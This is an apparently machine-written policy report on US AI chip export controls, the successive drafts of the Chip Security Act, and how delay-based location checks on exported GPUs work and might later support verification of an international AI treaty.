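# Export-control chip security mandates as a testbed for treaty verification

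## AI chip export controls and the two claims about treaty verification

AI chip export controls are national rules that limit who may buy the processors used to train and run large AI systems. The United States introduced the most consequential set in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, and tightened it a year later. The rules restrict where chips may go but give the government no way to find out where they went, and smugglers have exploited this. To address the problem, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Secretary of Commerce require location checks on exported AI chips.

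Chip security mandates are meant to stop smuggling. They also interest researchers who think governments may one day need a treaty to limit AI development, because the parties to such a treaty would also have to keep track of chips. Some of these researchers see export enforcement as practice for the treaty. The opposing worry is that enforcement will make China refuse any such treaty.

### The chips and the controls

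An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which first drew images for video games, and people in the field still call them GPUs. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, data-centre GPUs differ from gaming GPUs mainly in their massive parallel processing (doing many small calculations at once) and high memory bandwidth (moving data fast enough to supply those calculations).

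One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, one near the limit of what anyone can build. Training runs enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers along the way, so developers split the work across many chips that constantly exchange results. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that training requires 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Controls on training can therefore focus on large quantities of chips, but a small share of the world's supply would still be enough for a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give the world's stock of frontier AI chips as 20.2 million, of which 10,000 is about one in two thousand.

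The United States restricts AI chip exports partly to prevent dangerous uses of AI and partly because it is competing with China. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points to models that could help with biological and chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks on their own. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an April 2026 comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. That second motive makes it harder to turn the controls into a joint undertaking with China.

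The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Performance thresholds determine which chips they cover. A company needs a BIS licence to send a covered chip to a restricted destination. The licence applies to particular parties, quantities and destinations, and BIS can attach conditions to it. The paperwork includes a statement of who will use the chips and for what. BIS also checks some goods in person, before or after shipment, but CNAS counted only about 1,000 such checks in 2021. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge that even this would not fully close its resource gap.

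Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its authorization does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

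The sales chain makes diversion easier. Nvidia sells through server builders and a few large distributors, who supply a scattered network of resellers. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but BIS has to find them first. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, a standard that requires them to follow up on warning signs and forbids deliberate ignorance.

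A barred customer can also rent a chip without moving it. CSIS observes that a chip in Singapore has the same location whether it serves an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The Commerce Department has now issued rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will apply these rules worldwide and will require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool. Some sellers have gone further and told neoclouds that they will not supply any company that rents capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

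### Three terms for checking on a chip

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where it is supposed to be. For example, an inspector can read serial numbers in a data centre, or a server at a known place can time a signal to the chip and back, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, and sometimes of the software it runs. The checker sends a challenge, and only the chip can produce the right reply, using a secret key stored inside it. Without attestation, a timed signal would be weak evidence, because another computer could answer in the chip's place.

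A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that helps check or enforce a rule about the chip's use. CNAS (2024) reserves the term for mechanisms in data-centre AI hardware. These mechanisms range from reporting a chip's location to counting its calculations or disabling it if it lacks a valid licence. Much of the disagreement over them arises because people have different parts of this range in mind.

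### What a treaty would restrict

No treaty limiting AI development exists, but several groups have drafted one. The version Barnett works from bans training runs above a set amount of compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. States would gather their larger clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade. Existing models could keep running. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and three include export controls on AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners report each chip and its location to a central regulator, and every sale requires an update.

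The parties would want to check each other because a state that holds back alone risks falling behind. Each would gain most by cheating while the other complied, and neither can see into the other's data centres. Even an honest government that has registered every chip on its territory would still have to convince its rival that it has no hidden chips. A treaty would therefore need mutual verification, in which each party can confirm the other's compliance by means that both accept.

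Barnett finds some encouragement in the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring despite deep distrust. An essay in War on the Rocks is more pessimistic, drawing on the arms-control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's point that the access that shows a state is complying can also reveal its weaknesses to an adversary.

NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a "category error". If that is right, there is no treaty for which export enforcement could serve as a test. Treaty advocates can partly answer that they would count chips, which are physical objects made in a very small number of factories. But this answer weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given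 level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, so the same number of chips supports more capability each year.

### The testbed claim

The testbed claim is that national chip security mandates build technology, experience and institutions that later mutual verification can use. A chip security mandate is a national rule that exported AI chips must carry, or be covered by, a means of checking their location or detecting tampering. Avellar and Grunewald make the testbed claim most directly. Their paper is a practical guide to enforcing export controls within about a year. They argue that this narrow setting is a chance to test mechanisms that broader AI agreements could rely on, and that better enforcement would justify the effort in the meantime.

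*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly links location reports for export control to international cooperation, but the cooperation is against terrorist groups and rogue states. States that agree on whom to exclude have an easier job than rivals who must inspect each other.

Development time is a large part of the case for starting with export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the tools a treaty would most need are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering of calculations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. Governments that start only when they are alarmed enough to sign a treaty will therefore wait years for such tools. Export enforcement gives them a reason to start now. It also exposes location checks to real smugglers, who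 will attack them harder than any laboratory tester would.

Some methods might carry over almost unchanged. CNAS calculated how many random spot checks BIS would need to notice large-scale smuggling. Let S be the number of exported chips, N the number of missing chips worth detecting and p the confidence required. The number of inspections is then

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, but the chance that 229 checks all find nothing wrong is about 10 percent. An international inspectorate could use the same arithmetic, but it would need a register to draw the sample from. Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing such a register for BIS in 2026. The inspectorate would also learn nothing about chips that never entered the register, which a state planning to cheat on a treaty would presumably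 prefer to use.

Barnett's argument is stronger, and it does not depend on anyone learning from practice. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and once enough hardware has scattered, it may be impossible to find under a later treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips already have no known owner. Barnett therefore wants governments to fight smuggling now and to consider requiring location mechanisms in the next generation of chips. The argument holds even if China never accepts any American verification technology, because the benefit is knowing where the chips are. But Barnett asks for a lot, since the mechanism would always be on and the chip would not function unless it securely attested to its location.

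### The backlash claim

The backlash claim is that the same mandates make the states they target less willing to accept hardware verification. Among named authors, Ansari comes closest to making this claim. Ansari argues that remote disablement, location-based locking and enforcement built into hardware concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, with the United States dominant, and create "asymmetric geopolitical leverage that chip-importing states will resist". Ansari is writing about such mechanisms in general, not about the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS, the Act's draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches. The objection applies to a simple location check only if foreign governments do not believe that it differs from the mechanisms Ansari describes.

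There are signs that they do, or at least that they find it useful to say so. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. The next month CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, compared the bill to the American surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed and called it "a worrying escalation". A state broadcaster's public position is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept in private.

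CSIS gives the fullest account of how trust might erode, relying on the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme backed by the US National Security Agency to put encryption keys accessible to the government into consumer devices. Foreign competitors responded by marketing their products on privacy and sovereignty. ITI, a technology trade group whose members have sales to protect, makes the commercial version of the argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, saying that a government tracking mandate would push countries that ought to be customers towards alternatives. Both arguments are about markets rather than treaties.

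Aarne and Petrie (2025) supply the missing step in *Part III* of a study of hardware guarantees for AI chips, though they are sympathetic to the technology. They warn that existing commercial designs may not be secure enough for high-stakes international use, and that sufficiently suspicious states may fear hidden weaknesses and insist on a new design, built jointly from scratch. Together with Ansari, this makes the backlash claim look strong. China would first encounter on-chip verification as an American device for denying it chips, and would judge every later proposal by that experience. It would also have one more reason to build its own chips, which would carry no American mechanism.

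Both claims could be true at once, with the technology improving while the willingness to use it declines. Which loss matters more then depends on which is easier to repair. Barnett rates lost track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse and a state's refusal of verification as reversible, which favours tracking chips now and mending relations later. I̶t̶ ̶

is one author's judgement, though, and it covers refusal alone. If refusal takes the form of Chinese factories turning out AI chips that nobody outside China can track, the damage falls under another of Barnett's headings, lost track of new production, and that one is also difficult to reverse.

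### Five questions for the cases

The evidence on these claims comes from varied sources, including a bill, a company's software, a criminal case and the early history of nuclear safeguards, so we use five questions to compare them.

- Who is bound? US export rules follow chips that go abroad and the people who handle them. A treaty would bind every party's chips alike, including those in American data centres.
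- What is measured? A check may establish a chip's identity, its location or the work it is doing. A chip in exactly the right building can still train a forbidden model.
- Who runs the check? Avellar and Grunewald consider BIS, the exporter and an independent auditor accredited by BIS. All of them answer to Washington in some degree, and a rival state would want a hand in the process.
- Who must believe the result? A BIS official needs enough suspicion to open an investigation. A government deciding whether to hold back its own AI programme needs far more, possibly from equipment that its adversary designed.
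- What follows from a violation? BIS can impose civil penalties, and the Justice Department can indict smugglers and seek their extradition. No prosecutor can do that to a great power, and Barnett's list of possible responses to a state that breaks an AI treaty extends, in extreme cases, to military force.

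## The Chip Security Act and what it would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on exported AI chips, is not yet law. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act's sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025. The first version required a function on the chip itself, but the June 2026 text would accept a periodic stocktake at the data centre. This is the largest change, and it directly affects the testbed claim.

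### The January 2025 rule

BIS had already tried something similar by regulation. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited AI chip exports worldwide and offered authorizations to data-centre operators that met security conditions. For some authorizations to import large numbers of chips, these conditions included delay-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a known server to calculate the chip's maximum distance from it.

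The Trump administration abandoned the rule before that exchange could begin. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The rule therefore produced no record of how delay-based checks perform in working data centres, which is the kind of experience the testbed claim relies on.

### May 2025: a function on the chip

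Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, according to the House record. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced a companion bill, S. 1705, earlier that month. The bills gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require makers to equip covered chips with a location verification mechanism before the chips left the United States, moved from one foreign country to another, or changed hands within a foreign country.

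The methods had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. In practice, this ruled out waiting for new hardware and favoured software or firmware that existing chips could run.

The bills identified the chips by their numbers on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods subject to export controls. The main numbers are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Related entries ending in ".z" cover products that are listed elsewhere in the catalogue but reach the same performance.

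Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at the place named in the licence application, that a different user had it, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

Commerce also had to study mechanisms it might add later. A marked-up draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, dated 15 July 2025, shows the earlier wording of this requirement beside the edits. Under that wording, Commerce would have studied ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods", and ways to modify the function of illicitly acquired chips. If it judged any of these suitable, it would have had to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study.

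The study in the original bill covered workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing. A treaty that bans large training runs would need this. The study also covered ways to alter a chip that had reached the wrong owner, which is close to the remote disablement that Ansari expects importing states to resist.

### July and August 2025: a choice of methods

The July draft removed both topics from the list. Commerce would still study protection against tampering, along with any other method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. It could therefore still study workload verification, but Congress would no longer require it to.

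The draft also extended the 180-day deadline to one year and replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by". The new verb matters because an arrangement outside a chip can secure it. The draft then listed four acceptable kinds of arrangement:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for
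- delay-based checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can verify a chip's location "with significant confidence"

A company that chose certification would have to show that it kept continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips and their operation. This option suits American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad, because they could comply through record-keeping and physical security without sending timed signals to the chips.

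This greatly weakened the case for treating the mandate as a testbed for treaty verification. If every exporter can comply by taking inventories, the mandate may stop much smuggling without producing any new verification technology. It would still provide inspection experience that a treaty could use, but only with customers who had agreed to admit inspectors as a condition of purchase.

The July draft also addressed the fear of remote control. It said the Act should not be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside a permitted area. Under the same clause, the Act should not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity or to mandate hardware-based location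 verification.

Read literally, this clause limits what the Act orders Commerce to do and does not forbid kill switches. Commerce would keep any power it has under other laws to require one. The wording may be enough to reassure an American exporter, since Commerce would have to find and defend another legal basis, but it does not give a Chinese official the binding promise they might want.

The Act would also exempt companies that fabricate chips but don't design them, so its requirements would apply to Nvidia but not to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Treaty proposals, by contrast, tend to start verification at the factory.

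At the end of August 2025 the sponsor turned the bill into an amendment to the defence bill then before the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) kept the one-year deadline, the four methods, the reporting duty and the clause on kill switches. Parts of the draft were unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to complete its study of later mechanisms but only one year to report the results. It also authorised Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. This register is the part of the Act that most resembles a treaty institution, but its contents were still undecided, and a drafter had left the question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" beside the provision.

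### March 2026: where a chip is not

The amendment did not become law, and the bill went back to committee. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the previous week's indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro who was accused of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

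The 2025 versions of the bill required location verification. The committee's March version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), instead required a mechanism that could reliably verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Commerce would have to impose this requirement within a year, "to the maximum extent practicable".

This is easier to answer because a check can show that a chip has not gone to China without identifying its building, and a delay-based check is well suited to ruling out distant places. The change also narrows the duty. If a reseller in Malaysia passes a chip to an unauthorized Malaysian company, the chip has gone to the wrong user, but it has not reached a destination of concern unless Commerce adds Malaysia to the list. A treaty inspectorate could do little with the answer "not in China", because it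 would have to place each chip in a particular monitored facility, including chips inside China.

Rehman also objects that the bill, which kept on-site audits as one of the accepted methods, described them only as "periodic". An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating items before they arrive, or bring missing chips back for the day. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random times or at very short notice. The objection is sound. CNAS's calculation that a few hundred spot checks would reveal large-scale smuggling depends on BIS choosing the chips at random and the operator being unable to prepare. The word "periodic" allows Commerce to require such checks but does not oblige it to.

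### June 2026: an assessment first

In June the sponsor offered a longer version as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require an assessment before the mandate. Commerce would consult the public and other departments, identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a set that is technically feasible, cost-effective and consistent with American technological leadership. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations by day 270 and issue a final rule within a year.

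The one-year deadline therefore survived, but the duty became weaker. The March version limited the requirement to what was practicable, which a critic could dispute with engineering evidence. Under the June version, Commerce must require a mechanism only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in its own report. Commerce could still write a strong rule under this text, but if it were reluctant, it could recommend little and meet its duty by requiring little.

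The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require reporting, since the final rule "may include" it, but it broadens what can trigger a report. Under the 2025 texts, a licence holder had to report credible information that something was wrong, so a company that received no such information had nothing to report. The June text allows Commerce to require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under such a rule, a chip that stopped responding would have to be reported. Treaty verification would also need to make missing confirmation reportable, because a state that hides chips will not volunteer information about them.

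Commerce may also require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, depending on the risk of diversion. This makes sense for enforcement, but it means that delay-based checks might cover only a fraction of exported chips, with paperwork for the rest.

The table compares the main provisions.

| | May 2025 bills | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
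| Chips covered | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | The same, with power to narrow the rule to products marketed for AI data centres | Data-centre AI chips and computers, including functional equivalents; excludes central processors and most network switch chips |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in one year |
| Accepted methods | A location mechanism fitted to the chip | Audits, company certifications, delay-based checks or other mechanisms | The same options, singly or combined, varying by region and company |
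| Reporting diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | The same | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Later mechanisms to study | Protection against tampering, workload verification, altering illicitly acquired chips | Protection against tampering, plus any method Commerce thinks appropriate | The same |
| Adopting later mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them suitable | Mandatory if Commerce finds them suitable | Optional |
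| Kill switches and geofencing | No order to impose them, but a study of altering illicitly acquired chips | No order to impose them | No order to impose them |

The June text renames the company certifications "attestations", which may be confusing because the word can also mean cryptographic proofs that chips produce. Here it means a company's statements about its chips. The text also lets any entity that Commerce judges reliable make them, whereas the 2025 drafts accepted them only from companies headquartered in the United States. A foreign operator might therefore qualify, though the conditions on secure control still mention only American companies and their subsidiaries.

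The rule on hardware became slightly more permissive. The 2025 drafts said the Act did not mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism, but the June version says only that it does not mandate one that requires physical changes to hardware. A method that uses a secret key already stored in the chip would fit more easily under the new wording.

The Act could still contribute most to a treaty through its longer-term studies. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, Commerce would have to assess how well its mechanisms resist tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The reports would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. Treaty negotiators would want the cost estimate because a government may easily afford to defeat a check that an individual smuggler could not.

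But the purposes of these studies have narrowed. In the August 2025 draft, improvements could serve any foreign policy objective that Commerce considered appropriate, and preparing for an international agreement could have counted as one. The June list is limited to compliance with export law, detecting diversion, monitoring smugglers, American technological leadership, orderly implementation and responding to industry. An official who wanted to fund treaty research under that list would have to present it as export enforcement.

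A stronger mechanism might also not become compulsory until four years after enactment, because Commerce would have two years to complete the first study and up to two more to impose what it recommended. Rehman complains that some of the bill's deadlines fall later than Rehman's own estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, but notes that Commerce could act sooner.

### Who supports it and who opposes it

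The act has supporters in both parties. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked on the House bill with Huizenga, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs the Senate effort alongside Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Supporters' main argument is about smuggling. In Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, Representative John Moolenaar says the bill will "make it harder to steal from us" and protect American jobs.

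The sponsors also make an argument aimed at exporters. In the 2025 drafts' statement of purpose, they argue that better detection would allow looser export controls, so more foreign partners could receive larger shipments with less delay. The June amendment would require Commerce to recommend countries where controls could become more flexible if the chips carry security mechanisms. By this reasoning, the mechanisms would expand the market, because Washington could approve sales it would otherwise refuse. That depends on the government loosening its controls, but the bill requires only recommendations.

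The technology industry has opposed the bill, and its principal trade body for chips is the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Rehman assumes that pressure from the SIA lengthened the deadlines after May 2025. That is a guess, but several of the edits do respond to concerns that any chip company would have:

- Cost and performance. Commerce must analyse what each mechanism would cost and whether it would slow the chip.
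- Security. A tool that lets an outsider query a chip may give attackers a way in. Commerce must examine new vulnerabilities, and the Act does not direct it to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" cybersecurity. The adverb is new in the June version and weakens the protection.
- Foreign law. Some countries restrict the export of data, possibly including data about where a chip is. Commerce must explain how its rules would work there and allow flexible approaches.
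- Lost sales, which are also ITI's worry. Commerce must assess foreign competition every year and may waive the requirements.

To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the Act. It would then have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. Although this test is demanding, the waiver shows how far the mandate depends on American dominance of the market. If Chinese chips without any location check became common abroad, the United States could drop its own check, whereas a treaty would have to cover the Chinese chips too.

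According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, the feasibility of the checks was less contested in private than in public, with Nvidia telling Foster that the tracking was technically doable.

### The 2027 defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy each year, and legislators attach to it measures that might not pass alone. In mid-July 2026, Senate leaders included the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the Senate version of the bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office. The administration had not yet taken a public position. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

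The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, the Senate version had still passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Supporters meanwhile lobbied to keep the chip measures in the final compromise, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked for all three by name in a letter.

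On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls and would receive Commerce's reports under the Act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Scott's approval.

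As of 5 December, the main negotiators back the Act, but it is not yet law. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it. Congress has not released the bill's final text, so the Act's wording could follow the June amendment, the committee's March text or a new compromise. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the choice of methods has survived. If the June timetable also survives and the president signs in late December, Commerce's report would be due in July 2027 and its final rule by the end of that year.

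The other bills in the same package may affect how China receives the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Warren summarised the package as sending China neither chips nor the machines to make them, and added that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A diplomat who later wanted to present location checks as a neutral tool would have to separate them from that package.

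### Other countries in the text

The 2025 drafts and the June 2026 amendment mention other countries mostly as places where chips go. The 2025 statements of purpose describe allies and partners as customers whose hardware the checks would help guard. The June text requires Commerce to consult the State Department and takes foreign data laws into account, but it gives no foreign government a role in designing the mechanisms, running the checks or seeing the results. None of these versions mentions an international standard, an inspectorate or a treaty.

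Commerce could still invite allies to take part, since it has broad power to accept other mechanisms, but the results would be harder to share. The June amendment applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which protect information that the government collects from companies. Those rules help persuade companies to cooperate, but a foreign government could not rely on the checks if it is not allowed to see the results.

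The June amendment also ends with a section that requires the Defense Department to report every year on how China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. This pairing gives some support to the backlash claim, since any Chinese reader would find location checks and a study of Chinese missile forces in the same amendment.

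The Act differs most clearly from a treaty in its treatment of domestic chips. The June text makes explicit that the Act does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. Earlier versions had the same effect because they covered only chips that went abroad. These one-sided duties leave a reciprocity gap, since a treaty's duties bind every party. An American company could have to account for chips in a Malaysian data centre every few months, while an identical data centre in Virginia would face no checks under the Act.

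## Locating a chip by signal delay

Of the methods listed in the Chip Security Act, delay-based location verification would give a later treaty the most new technology to build on. Counting equipment would add less, because auditors already know how to do it. In a delay-based check, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) times the chip's reply. Because signal speed is limited, the reply time shows the farthest the chip could be from the server. That limit is the same in Virginia as in Malaysia, so the method could also be used on chips that were never exported.

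In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne argued for using signal delay and compared it with two more familiar ways of locating a device. A chip could report its own position from GPS satellites, or a checker could infer the position from nearby cell towers, wifi networks or an internet address. Both can be accurate to within a few hundred metres, but both are easy to fake. One research team spoofed a GPS receiver for about $200. Satellite signals also often don't reach the inside of a data centre. Timing gives a much rougher position, with an error of between 10 and 1,000 km, but making a distant chip look close would require beating the physical limit on how fast signals travel.

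### One exchange, step by step

A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how the check could run on existing chips. A single check goes roughly like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, and each proves its identity to the other.
2. The server sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts its clock.
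3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it.
4. The signed number travels back, and the server stops its clock.
5. The server checks the signature against the certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
6. The server repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result.

The server keeps the fastest result because congestion and detours can only add delay. It measures the delay with its own clock, so the chip does not need an accurate one.

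The challenge must be new each time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that a repeated or predictable challenge would let someone answer with a stored reply after the chip had moved. The server must also prove its identity. In some designs, the chip measures its own distance from several servers, and an engineer at the chip-security company Rambus warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that impostor servers could mislead such a chip about its location.

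Most GPUs cannot run this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same machine (the CPU) handles the connection and relays the messages that the GPU signs. The design document requires that the CPU be unable to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely. Otherwise the check would locate the CPU, and the GPU could be anywhere. The method also needs some cooperation from the party being checked, because the chip's owner has to adjust the data centre's firewall, which would normally block such signals.

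### The distance bound

Let T be the time between the challenge and the reply, p the part of that time the chip spends computing, v the highest speed at which the signal could travel, and d the distance between server and chip. The signal spends T − p in transit, and in that time it must cover the distance at least twice, once in each direction. So 2d ≤ v(T − p), which gives

d ≤ v(T − p) / 2.

This is a maximum. If the cable winds about, or the reply returns by a longer route, the chip is nearer than the bound.

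Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and receives a reply after 3 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the computing time is negligible, the signal travelled at most 600 km there and back, and the chip is within 300 km. Radio and laser links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would use that figure and get a limit of 450 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and 26 through fibre. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km from Singapore.

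The same reply is much less informative when the landmark is in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border. The chip is again within 300 km, but that circle includes part of southern China. To rule China out, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or about 0.9 milliseconds assuming they travel at the speed of light. A chip in Hanoi could meet either limit, but one 100 km to the south could not meet the stricter limit because its reply would take at least 1 millisecond through fibre. Under that limit, the check could not confirm that the chip was outside China, even though its owner was complying with the rules. IAPS gives the European example of Gdansk in Poland, which is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

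The choice of signal speed can decide the result even far from a border. IAPS took real network times for machines in Tokyo and Shanghai and assumed that the nearest landmark was in Osaka. The one-way time from Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed gives a maximum distance of 933 km and makes China implausible. The time from Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives 4,848 km and correctly keeps China as a possible location. At the speed of light, the maximum for Tokyo rises to about 1,400 km, and the nearest part of China is less than 1,000 km from Osaka. A chip correctly declared to be in Tokyo would then fail the check.

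A landmark in Tokyo would solve this problem. IAPS therefore suggests one landmark for each major city or subregion in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, while several would probably be enough for all of Africa or South America.

The computing time p matters less, at least when the chip only signs a number. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that signing probably takes under a millisecond, which adds at most 100 km to the circle's radius at fibre speed. The server can ignore p and accept a slightly larger circle. Subtracting too much is dangerous because, if the chip signs faster than the server assumes, the calculated circle will be too small and may exclude the chip's true location.

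With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes statistical methods, which use past measurements to find the most likely region. The design document uses a statistical method. Its landmarks time signals to one another and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95 percent of the measurements stay within it. This produces smaller regions than the speed-of-light limit does, but about 5 percent of those measurements exceeded the fitted maximum. An export investigator looking for leads can accept that error rate, but a government about to accuse another of cheating on a treaty would probably also want the speed-of-light limit, which no signal can exceed.

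### Fast, slow and missing replies

A fast reply with a valid signature proves that the chip's key is nearby, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS describes a signal from Moscow to New York that passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

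An owner can also delay replies on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever controls the machine can lengthen the time but cannot shorten it below what the distance requires. A longer time widens the circle of possible locations, and a long enough delay makes it include both the approved site and China.

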